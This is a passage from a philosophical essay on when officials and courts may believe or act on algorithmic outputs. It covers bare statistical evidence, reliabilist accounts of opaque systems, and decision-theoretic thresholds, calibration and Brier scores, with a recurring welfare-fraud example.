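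- **Retinopathy.** A country with too few eye specialists has software examine diabetic patients' retinal images for a disease that can blind them. The software is as accurate as human experts. Harry scores 2 out of 10, and the clinic tells him to come back in a year.

Holm thinks the evidence in all three is of the same kind as the evidence against Hank, but this is doubtful for Harry. The software examined a picture of Harry's own retinas, and the picture and the score would probably have been different if he had had the disease. His result may well pass the sensitivity test, which is one of Holm's grounds for premise 3. Hank's presence in the yard, by contrast, did not depend on whether he was guilty. Premise 3 could therefore be true without covering every program that works by statistics.

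Premise 2 has a stranger consequence in Hannah's case, because Holm's full rule is that a decision-maker should allocate the resource if *and only if* she is justified in believing that the person merits it. If scores never justify that belief, a child who scores 9 out of 10 fails the test just as Hannah does, and a county that had only scores would visit nobody. Doing nothing when in doubt protects the innocent in a criminal court, but here it endangers children. A visit is also how the county finds out whether a child is being mistreated, so the county cannot sensibly be required to hold the belief first. Likewise, the welfare office needs some ground for suspicion before it checks a claim, but should have a justified belief before it records fraud.

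Enoch, Spectre and Fisher reject premise 2 for a different reason. They agree that bare statistics lack sensitivity but deny that courts should sacrifice accuracy to get it. They ask readers to choose a legal system for their children. One convicts only on evidence that meets the epistemologists' standards, while the other uses less respectable evidence but convicts fewer innocent people. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher would choose the second, more accurate system. They object to statistical verdicts because of their effect on incentives instead. A prisoner who knows that the court will convict everyone in the yard has less reason to stay out of the attack.

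Holm replies that a decision also has to be legitimate, and that an institution concerned only with accuracy is betting on what a person is like when it ought to settle the question. But he finds it hard to accept that his argument would rule out the eye screening. He therefore treats the requirement as a *pro tanto* reason, which counts against relying on statistics but can be outweighed by other reasons. An institution may still rely on them if it is open about why the gain is worth it. This is a large concession, because it means the Merit Argument does not settle whether automated allocation is acceptable in general. Holm also does not say how much weight the reason should have.

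### A risk score and a DNA match

Schmidt and colleagues agree that a court needs more than bare statistics, but they argue that some software can provide it. In Holm's terms, they accept premise 3 but dispute how many programs step 4 applies to. They compare two American cases.

In *State v. Loomis*, Eric Loomis received a six-year prison sentence in connection with a drive-by shooting, although he admitted only to two lesser charges. The judge had considered a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a convicted person is to reoffend. Loomis objected that the score described people like him rather than him. Justice Bradley agreed that the program compares a person with a similar group, but she thought the sentence acceptable because the judge also had information about Loomis himself.

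Schmidt and colleagues regard the score as bare statistical evidence because it fails the test of normic support. If a man with a high score never reoffends, nobody has to explain it, since some people with high scores don't reoffend. They contrast this with a mother who testifies that her son has been on a downward spiral for years, using harder drugs and getting into more trouble with the law. If he suddenly stopped offending, people would look for a cause, such as a religious conversion or a stable relationship. That seems right about what would surprise us, but it doesn't guarantee that the mother predicts better than the program, and Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that individualised evidence can be unreliable.

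In *People v. Chubbs*, the only link between Martell Chubbs and a murder committed in 1977 was DNA from the scene, which matched his profile in a database. A program called TrueAllele compared two explanations of the match and calculated that it was 1.62 quintillion times as likely if Chubbs had left the DNA as if some unrelated Black person had. To turn this into a probability, Schmidt and colleagues start with the roughly 800,000 Black men then living in California and treat each as equally likely to be the source:

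(1.62 × 10¹⁸) / 800,000 ≈ 2 × 10¹²

The odds are about two trillion to one that the DNA came from Chubbs. Schmidt and colleagues argue that a court can reason from the match to its best explanation, even though the odds are still a statistic and improbable coincidences sometimes happen without any special explanation. If Chubbs left the DNA, that explains both the trace and the match. Otherwise, a second man left it and shares Chubbs's profile by an enormous coincidence. They hold that evidence always gives normic support to its best explanation. The argument does not help convict Hank, because the attack by 99 prisoners is explained just as well if the other 99 carried it out.

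They restrict this reasoning to extreme probabilities. At 95%, they say, a coincidental match would be no great surprise and the evidence would not be individualised. They don't specify the probability at which this changes. The distinction therefore seems to depend on probability after all, although they reply that a huge coincidence also makes an explanation less simple and less coherent.

The result also depends heavily on the program's number. An earlier laboratory analysis had put the chance of a random match at one in 10,000. At that rate, about 80 of the 800,000 men would match by chance, and the probability that Chubbs was the source would be only about 1.2%. Schmidt and colleagues mention the discrepancy but assume for the sake of argument that TrueAllele was right. They describe Chubbs as convicted on this evidence, but according to the headline of the news report they cite, he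 pleaded no contest. If so, no jury had to decide whether the DNA was enough.

### Fair shares of the law's burdens

Bolinger, now writing as Renée Jorgensen, gives a moral objection to risk scores that does not depend on what justifies belief. In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* (Jorgensen, 2021), she interprets the right to be treated as an individual as a right to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of law. Other people's crimes do not entitle the state to impose extra costs on someone who resembles them. She allows the criminal law to use a factor for prediction only under three conditions:

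- People can control whether the factor applies to them.
- They can know that the state uses it, and roughly how.
- Any burdens they cannot avoid are outweighed by benefits to the same people.

Age and sex fail the condition about control. Neighbourhood, income and schooling also fail it, since people have little real chance of changing them, and they often reflect earlier injustice. Buying large amounts of ammonium nitrate fertiliser, for example, can meet it. Models that discover unexpected correlations are a particular problem, because they can make harmless behaviour count against people who had no way of knowing that it would.

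Jorgensen also sees little accuracy to offset these harms. COMPAS uses up to 137 features and is right about 68% of the time, and she reports that a crude predictor using only a person's birthdate and number of prior convictions did better. She worries even about using low scores only to spare people bail, since the benefit would go mostly to those without the markers of disadvantage. She is more hopeful about using predictions for white-collar crime, where extra scrutiny is mostly a nuisance to people who have the resources to deal with it.

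Her objection does not depend on Holm's premise 3, because it would hold even if a score did justify belief. She also does not accept his conclusion as a general rule, because she would permit some purely statistical predictions. She replaces premise 2 with a requirement of fairness. Unlike the tests of evidence, this requirement explains why it is worse to hold someone's poor neighbourhood against them than a suspicious purchase, even if the two predict crime equally well.

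### Chiao's defence of accuracy

Chiao starts from what he calls the Anodyne Thought, that we always have a reason to want more accurate verdicts, which other values may outweigh but never cancel. This conflicts with the Powerful Intuition, that showing something to be true of many people just like you is very different from showing it to be true of you. He thinks this intuition explains why people would be uneasy about algorithmic judges even if engineers made them fair, transparent and intelligible.

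Chiao writes about courts and does not discuss Holm, but his argument bears most directly on premise 2. If accuracy always counts, an accurate method has something in its favour whether or not it justifies belief. Holm could accept the Anodyne Thought, since he treats his requirement as a reason that other reasons can outweigh. The remaining dispute is over how much the lack of individualised evidence should count against such a method, and Chiao tries to show that it counts for little.

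He points out that individualised evidence also depends on generalisations. A court believes an eyewitness because people can generally recognise and remember faces. A judge who refuses bail after noting that a man uses drugs and has no job is generalising about drug users and the unemployed, much as a risk program does, except that nobody has tested the judge's generalisations. Statistical evidence therefore can't be defined as evidence that relies on generalisations. This objection doesn't apply to sensitivity or normic support, which both allow an eyewitness's evidence to rest on generalisations.

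Courts also accept statistics more often than you would expect from the prison yard example. Sometimes the legal question is about a probability. At a bail hearing, the court decides whether someone is at elevated risk of fleeing, not whether he will flee. A bank could likewise say that applicants earn a loan by being a low risk, which would change the merit property in Holm's first premise and let statistics support the required belief directly. In other cases, refusing statistics seems unjust. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a death row prisoner presented figures to show that in Georgia people who killed white victims were far more likely to be sentenced to death. The Supreme Court rejected his claim by five votes to four because he could not show that any official had discriminated against him in particular.

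Chiao proposes a probabilistic account of tracking the truth as an alternative to sensitivity. Sensitivity concerns a single supposition, that this defendant was innocent. Chiao would judge a method by its results over many cases, as doctors judge a medical test by the share of sick people it detects and the share of healthy people it clears. He calls this diagnosticity. A method can do well on this measure even if it would have failed to clear the one innocent man in the yard. This removes one argument for premise 3 but does not affect normic support, and Chiao does not claim that statistics justify belief.

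Convicting everyone in the prison yard gives 99 correct verdicts and one wrongful conviction, while acquitting everyone gives 99 wrongful acquittals. Convicting everyone fails to clear the one innocent person there. But if the police had initially suspected another 9,900 people in the town, convicting only those in the yard would clear 9,900 of the 9,901 innocent people. Chiao concludes that how well a statistic discriminates depends on who was initially under suspicion, though he grants that clearing people nobody suspected doesn't count in a rule's favor.

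Diagnosticity also shows that the prison yard is a poor model of the welfare office. Once suspicion has narrowed to the hundred prisoners, each has a 99% probability of guilt, but that figure can't help distinguish Hank from the innocent man. The office's original model is 18 times as likely to flag a fraudulent claim as an honest one, so it helps tell them apart, even though most of its flags are wrong.

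Chiao's last target is an argument from the rule of law. The state may punish Hank only if he broke the law, and courts exist to check this in each case. A court that convicts because most people like him are guilty has, on this argument, let the state act without checking. Chiao gives three replies:

- Accuracy matters too. Any legal system that convicts anyone must accept some risk of convicting the innocent in order not to acquit too many of the guilty.
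- The rule of law also requires courts to treat like cases alike, which they cannot do without generalising about which features matter.
- Courts may not be the only institutions that can keep power within the law. Many people cannot afford a lawyer, and some would rather not explain themselves in public.

He illustrates the last reply with a speed camera reliable enough to issue tickets automatically, whose quality protects drivers from arbitrary treatment. But the camera measures the driver's own car. If the driver had gone more slowly, the reading would have been lower, and if the reading was wrong, there would be a fault to look for. The reading therefore passes the tests that the 99% figure fails, and an opponent of bare statistics could accept the camera's tickets without giving up the Powerful Intuition.

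## The case for believing a reliable system without knowing its reasons

A driver who gets a ticket from a speed camera probably cannot explain how the camera measured her speed, and neither can most of the officials who send the tickets. They rely on the camera because it is nearly always right. People rely on their eyes in the same way, and a child knows there is a cup on the table long before she learns what a retina is.

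According to process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979, whether a belief is justified depends only on whether it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Seeing with good eyesight and reading a working thermometer are reliable processes in this sense, while wishful thinking is not. If the theory is right, an official may be entitled to believe an output that nobody can explain, as long as the system is right often enough.

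In its simplest form, reliabilism seems to count too many beliefs as justified. Someone who believed that each of the hundred prisoners in the yard was guilty would be right 99 times out of 100, so by this theory her belief that Hank is guilty would be justified. Most epistemologists deny that it is. A reliabilist can accept the result or require more for justification than a high proportion of true beliefs. Writers on algorithms usually require more, but for reasons unrelated to the prisoner example.

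### Treatments nobody could explain

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors already rely on treatments without knowing why they work. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they still do not know exactly why lithium steadies people's moods. They were entitled to prescribe these drugs because patients who took them did better. London would judge diagnostic software in the same way, by testing how accurate it is. He thinks that insisting on an explanation could deprive patients of a more accurate system. He also thinks that a plausible explanation is no substitute for a test, since many treatments that made sense in theory turned out to be useless or harmful.

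The comparison with drugs favours only software that has passed tests as strict as a drug trial. A high score on a set of stored scans is weaker evidence, because a trial follows what happens to patients. The beliefs required also differ. A doctor can prescribe lithium because it helps many people, without believing that it will help this patient, but an official who records that a claimant committed fraud has to believe something about that claimant.

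### Durán's reliability indicators

Juan Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) adapts reliabilism to software under the name "computational reliabilism". He starts from the problem of opacity. A model may contain millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can survey every step between an input and an output. The usual remedy is to uncover enough of the inner workings to show where the output came from. Durán thinks this cannot justify believing the output, because it uses the model's workings to support what those same workings produced.

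Durán argues instead that a person is justified in believing an output if a reliable algorithm produced it. An algorithm is reliable if it tends to give true outputs, where "true" means accurate enough for the purpose. This tendency is more than a good record so far, so people need other signs of it, which Durán calls reliability indicators. These are the methods, practices and expertise that help make an algorithm reliable. When suitable indicators are in place, a user may believe an output without tracing how the algorithm arrived at it.

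He compares this with trusting a microscope, which doesn't require the user to trace the light through its lenses. Its makers used the laws of optics to build and calibrate it, its user is trained to recognise what she sees, and other scientists can accept or reject what she reports.

Durán lists three kinds of indicator. The first is technical performance, which covers how people code, test and maintain the software. For example, if a program predicts the course of a disease, its developers can compare its predictions with the records of earlier patients. Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, lacked this kind of support. Its makers had not tested the software properly, its error messages were cryptic, and it gave patients overdoses of radiation.

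The second kind is scientific practice, meaning that the algorithm draws on the concepts and established knowledge of its field. Durán's example of an algorithm that lacks this is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 ID photos into criminals and non-criminals. They reported an AUC of 0.954, which means that a randomly chosen "criminal" photo had about a 95% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen "non-criminal" one. Durán mistakes this for the network being right about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, it did no better than chance, which suggests that the original labels correlated with some pattern in the photos. Durán still denies that the network's output could justify believing that a person is a criminal, because nothing in the network reflects what is known about crime.

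Suppose the network did sort new faces correctly 95% of the time. A simple reliabilist would have to call the resulting beliefs justified. Durán could reply that the missing science is evidence that the network would do worse on other people's faces, and he does doubt that its performance would survive a larger and more varied set of photos. Or he could reply that the science is required in its own right, which would make justification depend on something besides reliability. The first reply fits reliabilism better, but he seems to mean the second, since he calls technical performance necessary but not sufficient.

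The third kind of indicator is social, such as debate, replication and testing by a wider community. In 2020, researchers used the BenevolentAI system to search for existing drugs that might help against COVID-19, and it picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug. The system used a search method with a good history and a map of known links between genes, diseases and drugs, so it had indicators of the first two kinds. Other scientists then warned that baricitinib could weaken patients' defences against other viruses. The researchers largely accepted the warning, and further laboratory tests supported the drug. Durán treats this debate and testing as part of what makes the system reliable. But once scientists have tested baricitinib itself, they have direct evidence about it and hardly need the algorithm's reliability to justify their belief.

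Durán says that the importance of the indicators varies with the context and that none of them guarantees reliability, but he does not say how to weigh them against each other. Two careful assessors could therefore disagree about the same system.

### Rare but egregious errors

Reliabilists judge a system by how often it errs, but the philosopher Paul Humphreys objected in a 2020 talk that some errors matter far more than others. Suppose a face-recognition program has an excellent record of identifying suspects and then makes one egregious misidentification. Its error rate has barely changed, but Humphreys thinks we may no longer regard it as a source of knowledge.

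A human example shows why this is plausible. If an interpreter translates a thousand sentences well and then translates "good morning" as "the bridge is closed", her listeners will wonder whether she knows the language at all, because the blunder casts doubt on how she produced the other thousand. A reliabilist can agree with that much, since one strange error may reveal a fault that will cause others.

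Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) replies to Humphreys with four conditions for keeping, suspending or revising trust in an algorithm. The first concerns bad luck, and says that a blunder caused by a random fault does not count against the algorithm. To check whether the fault was random, users should rerun the algorithm under similar conditions. If the same blunder comes back, it is probably systematic.

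Few of the errors that worry people can be excused on the grounds that they disappear when the system is run again. A trained classifier normally gives the same answer to the same photo, so nearly all its mistakes will recur. A language model draws its words at random, so a rerun can make a persistent error look like a one-off. A falsehood that appears in one run out of fifty will probably be absent from the second run, even though the model will go on producing it.

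The second condition deals with changed circumstances. A face-recognition system that works on bare faces may fail when people wear surgical masks. Durán holds that users should then suspend their trust until the masks come off or engineers adapt the system. He compares this with eyesight, which people stop relying on in fog and rely on again when the fog clears.

The third applies when people have trusted an algorithm for the wrong reason, as with the network that sorted faces. They may keep relying on an indicator until a better one that would undermine their belief becomes available, and then they have to switch to it.

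The fourth covers indicators that nobody thought of. NarxCare, which scores patients' risk of misusing opioids, wrongly flagged a woman named Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were under her name. Durán answers that doctors and other experts should scrutinise critical outputs like this one, and that their judgement can override any earlier verdict on the algorithm.

The last two conditions cover how people should respond once they have discovered a blunder, but they don't show that Kathryn's doctors were wrong to believe the score before then. If the program was reliable enough for patients in general, a reliabilist may have to say that the doctors' belief was justified but false, like Julia's belief about her birthday. That may be correct about the doctors, but it doesn't help Kathryn.

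Durán's last point against Humphreys is stronger. If a single egregious error discredited a source, no source of belief, human or mechanical, could be trusted. Baricitinib may be dangerous for people with weak immune systems, but he sees no reason to stop trusting BenevolentAI about everyone else.

### Reliable over which cases?

That reply assumes that we can divide an algorithm's cases into those where it is reliable and those where it is not. Reliabilists have long had trouble saying how to do this, a difficulty philosophers call the generality problem. When a caseworker believes an output, she is believing a computer, believing this fraud model, and believing this model about a claimant with two jobs. All three descriptions are accurate, but each covers a different set of beliefs, with its own proportion of true ones.

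Choosing the narrowest description of a process does not help, because it removes the difference between justification and truth. Someone who adds numbers when he should multiply them will nearly always be wrong, but he will get 2 × 2 right. If we describe his process as "adding to multiply 2 by 2", it is perfectly reliable. If we describe every process this narrowly, all true beliefs become justified and all false ones unjustified.

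Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, separates the choice of process from the choice of cases over which to measure it. A user who believes whatever appears on the screen follows the same process every time. But almost any image classifier is unreliable when measured over every possible input. In one experiment he cites, a classifier that recognised vehicles in normal positions got 97% of their possible poses wrong. He thinks people can still form justified beliefs from such systems in ordinary use, so reliability must be measured over a smaller range of cases.

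An invented system for recognising faces shows how much the range matters:

| | Cases | Correct | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 9,000 | 8,800 | 97.8% |
| Group B | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |

The system is 95% reliable overall but only 70% reliable for group B. The overall figure stays high because only a tenth of the cases come from that group. Real systems can have gaps this large. Buijsman cites tests of programs that classify faces by gender, a task where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was about 99% for white men and 65.3% for the group with the worst results.

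He restricts the range in two ways, the first of which is by input. To judge a belief about one face, we should look at how the system does on similar faces, allowing only plausible changes and excluding ones like a third eye. Suppose the standard is 90% and the system meets it for group A but not for group B. A user is then justified in believing the system about someone in group A but not about someone in group B, even though the user did the same thing both times.

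The second restriction is by content. A system may recognise teapots well and printers badly, so a belief that something is a teapot should depend on its record with teapots. Buijsman would count both the cases where the system returned "teapot" and those where it should have. For the welfare office's model, this gives:

"Fraud": 90 / (90 + 495 + 10) ≈ 15.1%

"Honest": 9,405 / (9,405 + 10 + 495) ≈ 94.9%

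Of the unflagged claims, 99.9% were honest. The lower figure also counts the 495 honest people whom the model flagged. Their treatment matters when we judge the model, but it gives a caseworker no reason to doubt that an unflagged claimant is honest, so the 99.9% is the better guide to what she should believe about that claimant.

Buijsman leaves open how similar two inputs have to be. He requires a fairly large range, so that nobody can defend the man who adds by pointing to 2 × 2, and he says we should not draw its boundaries according to where the system happens to be right. The rule about boundaries is awkward in practice, because people often discover a group like B by looking at where the errors fall. He also requires that the system's success within the range not be accidental, but leaves a full account to later work.

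### The person reading the screen

The argument so far assumes that the user believes every output. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (2026), Michael Schmidt and Heinrich Blatt of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology object that real users differ, and that how a user responds to an output is part of the process that leads to her belief. Their example is a rescue robot whose screen might label an object "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that the object is certainly a door, while someone who knows the software's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore lead to a reliably formed belief in one person and an unreliably formed one in another.

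The robot also maps radiation, using a method designed for sources that are solid objects. Suppose the map is right in 95 rooms out of 100, and the five errors are all in laboratories with contaminated air. A police officer who believes every map will be right 95% of the time. An officer using the same robot who has learned to disregard the map in such laboratories will be right every time she relies on it. Similarly, a welfare caseworker who takes a flag to mean "fraud" will usually be wrong, but she will be right if she takes it to mean "more likely than most claims to be fraudulent".

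Schmidt and Blatt also want the required level of reliability to rise with the moral stakes. They use a well-known example in which you put off depositing a cheque because you remember that the bank opens on Saturdays. If a delay would cost you a small fee, your memory seems enough for you to know that the bank will be open, but if a delay would be disastrous, you don't seem to know until you have checked. Some philosophers reject this and say that the stakes affect only what you should do. If Schmidt and Blatt are right, a program that is 95% reliable might justify a belief about traffic but not one about a suspect.

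Most users cannot assess any of this for themselves. Schmidt and Blatt would have independent institutions certify systems by examining both the system and the training of the people who use it. Developers would have to tell the certifiers about their main design choices, the problems they foresee and the precautions they have taken. This disclosure brings back some of the transparency that Durán hoped to do without. Certification also goes beyond simple reliabilism, which holds that a reliable process justifies a belief even if nobody knows that the process is reliable. An office deciding whether to buy a system needs evidence that it is reliable, so the stricter requirement seems right in practice. The official may still believe an output without knowing the reasons for it, as long as someone has reasons for trusting the system.

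### Instrument, expert or neither

The reasons for believing such a system might be familiar ones. *Computational Beliefs* (Grindrod, 2019) compares believing a learning algorithm with believing a thermometer. If Google Maps shows a traffic jam, a driver can be justified in believing there is one. She isn't taking anyone's word for it, because the app has no beliefs or intentions and only seems to be telling her something.

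Grindrod thinks a user needs a positive reason to trust an app. In his example, an unknown app appears on Bertrand's phone and reports that someone in California has read his paper and was not impressed. Bertrand has no reason to believe it. He could get one by checking the app's reports over time, by hearing from someone he trusts that it is accurate, or by learning that a competent company designed it to make such reports.

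Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, agrees that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, which uses networks with many layers of adjustable connections, but denies that it earns trust the way instruments do. He argues that good test results are not enough, because two networks with equal scores may behave differently in use and nobody can inspect them to see which will fail.

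Some instruments work because of a physical process. In a Geiger counter, radiation frees electrons in a gas, those electrons free others, and the device detects the resulting charge. People can rely on such a process before they understand it. Astronomers used telescopes without an adequate theory of lenses, and alchemists tested acids with litmus centuries before anyone had heard of pH. These cases seem to support London, but Duede thinks they don't carry over to deep learning. Within the right limits, a law of nature ensures that litmus changes colour, whereas a network's output depends on a formula it learned in training.

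Other instruments, such as computer simulations, work by carrying out a procedure. Scientists trust a simulation because they know which equations it solves and when its methods apply. They know the arithmetic a deep network performs, but not what general rule it amounts to, if any, or where that rule would fail. The network also differs from a human expert, whose reliability depends on having good reasons for what she says. Duede concludes that trust in deep learning needs a new kind of justification.

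His contrast with physical instruments is less sharp for some systems than for others. In Holm's eye-screening case, a causal chain runs from Harry's retina to his score, but no law guarantees the last link. Careful testing and Durán's other indicators might partly make up for the missing law, though no one has shown that they do so fully.

Grindrod himself points out that someone who doesn't understand a thermometer can turn to others in her community who do if it seems to go wrong, whereas nobody fully understands how a learning algorithm reached a particular output. He also thinks that such algorithms leave a gap in responsibility. If a colleague wrongly tells you that the road is clear, you can blame him for his carelessness, but if the app makes the same mistake, there is no one to blame in that way. The gap is smaller when an institution such as the welfare office acts on the output,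 because the institution then has to answer for it.

### When conditions change

Reliabilists accept that justified beliefs can be false. If an office forms 10,000 beliefs using a system that is 99% reliable, it can expect about 100 of them to be false, and the people affected may be unable to prove the error. A reliabilist defence of the official's belief is therefore no reason to deny anyone an appeal.

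The entitlement also depends on conditions staying much as they were when people established that the system was reliable. Buijsman mentions fraud-detection programs that treated a sudden purchase of garden equipment as suspicious. During the pandemic this stopped being a good sign of fraud. Moving a system can have a similar effect. According to Durán, IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. (A mismatch does not prove that the program was wrong, and Durán notes reports that IBM had exaggerated its success.)

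When a flag stops being a good sign of fraud, it still looks the same on the caseworker's screen, so she may go on believing it when she is no longer entitled to. The office can detect the change only by continuing to compare the model's outputs with what its investigators find, including in a sample of claims that the model did not flag.

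## The case for using outputs as probabilities and nothing more

Reliabilists ask when a caseworker may believe a model's output. Decision theorists, who study how to choose when the outcome is uncertain, think she can act without that belief. She can treat fraud as 15.4% likely, weigh that probability against how bad each possible mistake would be, and revise it if new evidence comes in. She never has to treat the flag as establishing that the claimant cheated, so nobody has to say what would justify doing so.

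### Belief by degrees

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey defended this view for science in 1956. He was replying to Richard Rudner, who had argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgments, because they accept or reject hypotheses, and how much evidence they need depends on how bad a mistake would be. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. One hypothesis can bear on many decisions, and a mistake may be trivial in one and fatal in another, so no single amount of evidence is enough for all of them. A scientist who reports a probability lets each user judge how serious a mistake would be for their own decision. The same argument applies to a fraud flag, since an investigator, a payments clerk and a housing official may all use the same file for different purposes.

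An office that records probable claims as facts can also go wrong when it combines them. Suppose it records as fact anything at least 90% probable, and ends a tenancy once it has recorded three particular facts. If each is 90% probable and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.9³, or about 73%, but the file lists them as facts without any record of that uncertainty.

Jeffrey also worked out how to learn from evidence that is itself uncertain. In his example, someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight and comes away thinking that it is probably green but may be blue. If q is her new credence in the evidence E, her new credence in a hypothesis H should be:

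P(H | E) × q + P(H | not E) × (1 − q)

Suppose a flagged claimant sends a blurred photograph of a payslip that would explain her irregular income. The caseworker puts the chance of fraud at 2% if the payslip is genuine and 60% if it is forged. After studying the photograph she is 90% confident that it is genuine, so her credence in fraud should be 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.60 × 0.1 = 7.8%, down from 15.4%. She never has to record the payslip as genuine. (The rule assumes that the photograph changed only her view of whether the payslip is genuine, and not the 2% or the 60%.)

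Sarah Moss argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) that a credence can itself be knowledge. If she is right, an official who has only credences can still know something about the case. A doctor who has studied the trials, for example, can know that a patient will probably recover, while a relative who is equally confident out of hope does not know it.

Moss supports only part of the decision theorists' case. She thinks a civil court must know that the defendant is probably liable, and that group statistics often don't give it even this knowledge, because the court may have to keep in mind that the defendant could be an exception. On a view like hers, the office could know that 15.4% of flagged claims are fraudulent without knowing that this claimant's claim has a 15.4% chance of being fraudulent.

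### Weighing two mistakes

Let p be the probability that a claimant committed fraud. Acting against an honest claimant costs C1, failing to act against a fraudulent one costs C2, and correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of acting is then (1 − p) × C1, and the expected cost of not acting is p × C2. Acting is cheaper when

(1 − p) × C1 < p × C2

Adding p × C1 to both sides gives C1 < p × (C1 + C2), so the office should act if

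p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. Suppose a missed fraud costs 10, a needless inquiry 1 and a wrongful stop of payment 20. The 585 flagged claims, of which 495 are honest, then give these figures:

| Action | Threshold | Cost of acting on every flag | Cost of ignoring every flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an inquiry | 1 / 11 = 9.1% | 495 × 1 = 495 | 90 × 10 = 900 |
| Stop payment | 20 / 30 = 66.7% | 495 × 20 = 9,900 | 90 × 10 = 900 |

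If the probability is 15.4%, the office should inquire but not stop payment. The payslip that lowered one claimant's probability to 7.8% put it below both thresholds, so the office should pay her without inquiring.

The formula compares each action only with doing nothing. If an inquiry always finds the truth, at these costs it is better than stopping payment at any probability below 100%, because it costs an honest claimant 1 instead of 20. The 66.7% threshold therefore matters only when the office cannot inquire in time, for example because the money would already be gone.

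Someone also has to decide how bad each mistake is. An office that rated a wrongful stop at 1.5 would get a threshold of 13% and would cut off all 585 people. The mathematics does not rule this out, but writing down the 1.5 gives claimants a definite figure to dispute. An office that leaves its software at the default threshold of 0.5 has also made a judgment about the two mistakes, since 0.5 is the right threshold for a probability only if they are equally bad.

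### Courts that must answer yes or no

A court has to find a company liable or not liable, and cannot just announce a probability. In *Problems with Probability*, Casey and Niblett ask how judges should turn a probability into a decision. In their hypothetical case, a cyclist named Pattie is hurt while swerving to avoid a speeding car and sues Delivery Inc. for $1 million. Software reads a grainy picture of the number plate and gives an 80% probability that the car belonged to Xavier, who drives for the firm. A second program compares the case with earlier judgments and gives an 80% probability that a court would class Xavier as an employee, which would make the firm liable.

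Casey and Niblett would let the court treat the first 80% as if it were 100%. Either Xavier was driving or he was not, and the usual civil standard of "more likely than not" keeps mistakes to a minimum. They compare it to guessing the colours of 100 balls, 80 of them black. Someone who always guesses black will be right 80 times. Someone who guesses black 80 times and white 20 times can expect to be right 64 times on the first group and 4 on the second, or 68 in all. (Casey and Niblett print 72, which is a slip.)

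A decision theorist can agree with all of this, because a verdict is an act, like stopping a payment, and acting doesn't require belief. A player can always guess black without believing that every ball is black. The threshold formula gives the civil standard of 50% when wrongly making a defendant pay is as bad as wrongly rejecting a claim. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, as an old legal maxim suggests, the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 91%.

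The second 80% is harder to use. There may be no right answer about Xavier's status for a court to discover, only the fact that judges would decide 80 out of 100 such cases one way and 20 the other. A rule that every case above 50% succeeds would change the result in those 20. It would also change settlements. Without the rule, Pattie and the firm would settle for about $800,000, but with it she could hold out for nearly the full million. Raising a claimant's chance from 49% to 51% would change the award from nothing to the full amount. Two models can easily differ by that much, so the parties would fight over which one to use.

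Casey and Niblett consider three other ways to convert the prediction:

- The court could award 80% of the damages. A defendant with a 2% chance of losing would then always have to pay something.
- It could draw lots, so that 80 in 100 such claimants win. Identical cases would then end differently by design.
- It could let the program settle cases below 5% or above 95% and leave the rest to judges. Someone would have to draw the lines, and widening them to save time brings back the problems of the 50% rule.

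The award of 80% comes closest to acting on a probability, and it shows that legal outcomes need not be all or nothing. But adopting it would mean abandoning the idea that people pay damages because they are liable.

Treating a verdict as an act also does not settle what the court should record. Other people will rely on a finding that Xavier was driving when they make decisions in which mistakes have different consequences, and this was Jeffrey's reason for keeping the probability. But a legal system needs disputes to end, and a probability can always change. An office could meet this need by making its decisions final after a certain date, without asserting that the claimant cheated. It could not avoid that assertion where the law penalises people for lying, because the penalty expresses blame, and Buchak argued that blame requires a belief about what the person did. The case for using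 only probabilities is therefore much stronger for opening inquiries than for condemning anyone.

### Calibration and honest forecasts

The woman with two part-time jobs has a score of 0.71. An official who took this for a probability would see that it exceeds 66.7% and stop her payments. The cost formula is safe to use only with numbers that behave like probabilities, which means that they must be calibrated. If f(X) is the model's stated probability for a case X, and Y is 1 when the case turns out positive and 0 when it does not, the model is calibrated if, for every value q that it states,

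P(Y = 1 | f(X) = q) = q

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) credits this demanding definition to the statistician Philip Dawid and explains it with the example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 30% of the days when she gives a 30% chance of rain, and the same should hold for every other figure she uses. A much weaker test requires only that her average forecast match the overall share of rainy days.

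Calibration is not enough to make forecasts useful. A forecaster who knew nothing about any claimant could state the base rate, 1%, for all 10,000 claims. Since 100 of them are fraudulent, she would be perfectly calibrated. But 1% is below both of the office's thresholds, so the office would never investigate anyone. Her forecasts would be useful for little besides estimating total losses.

A score introduced by the meteorologist Glenn Brier in 1950 tells such forecasters apart. It takes the gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0), squares it, and averages the squares over all cases. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not, so lower is better. Three ways of forecasting fraud at the welfare office compare as follows:

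| Stated probability of fraud | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% for every claim | Yes | 0.0099 |
| 15.4% for flagged claims, 0.1% for the others | Yes | 0.0086 |
| 100% for flagged claims, 0% for the others | No | 0.0505 |

The model improves on the base rate when the office reads its flags as probabilities, but if the office reads them as facts, it does about five times worse than it would without a model.

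The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose a caseworker's credence is p but she states q. Her expected score is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = (q − p)² + p × (1 − p)

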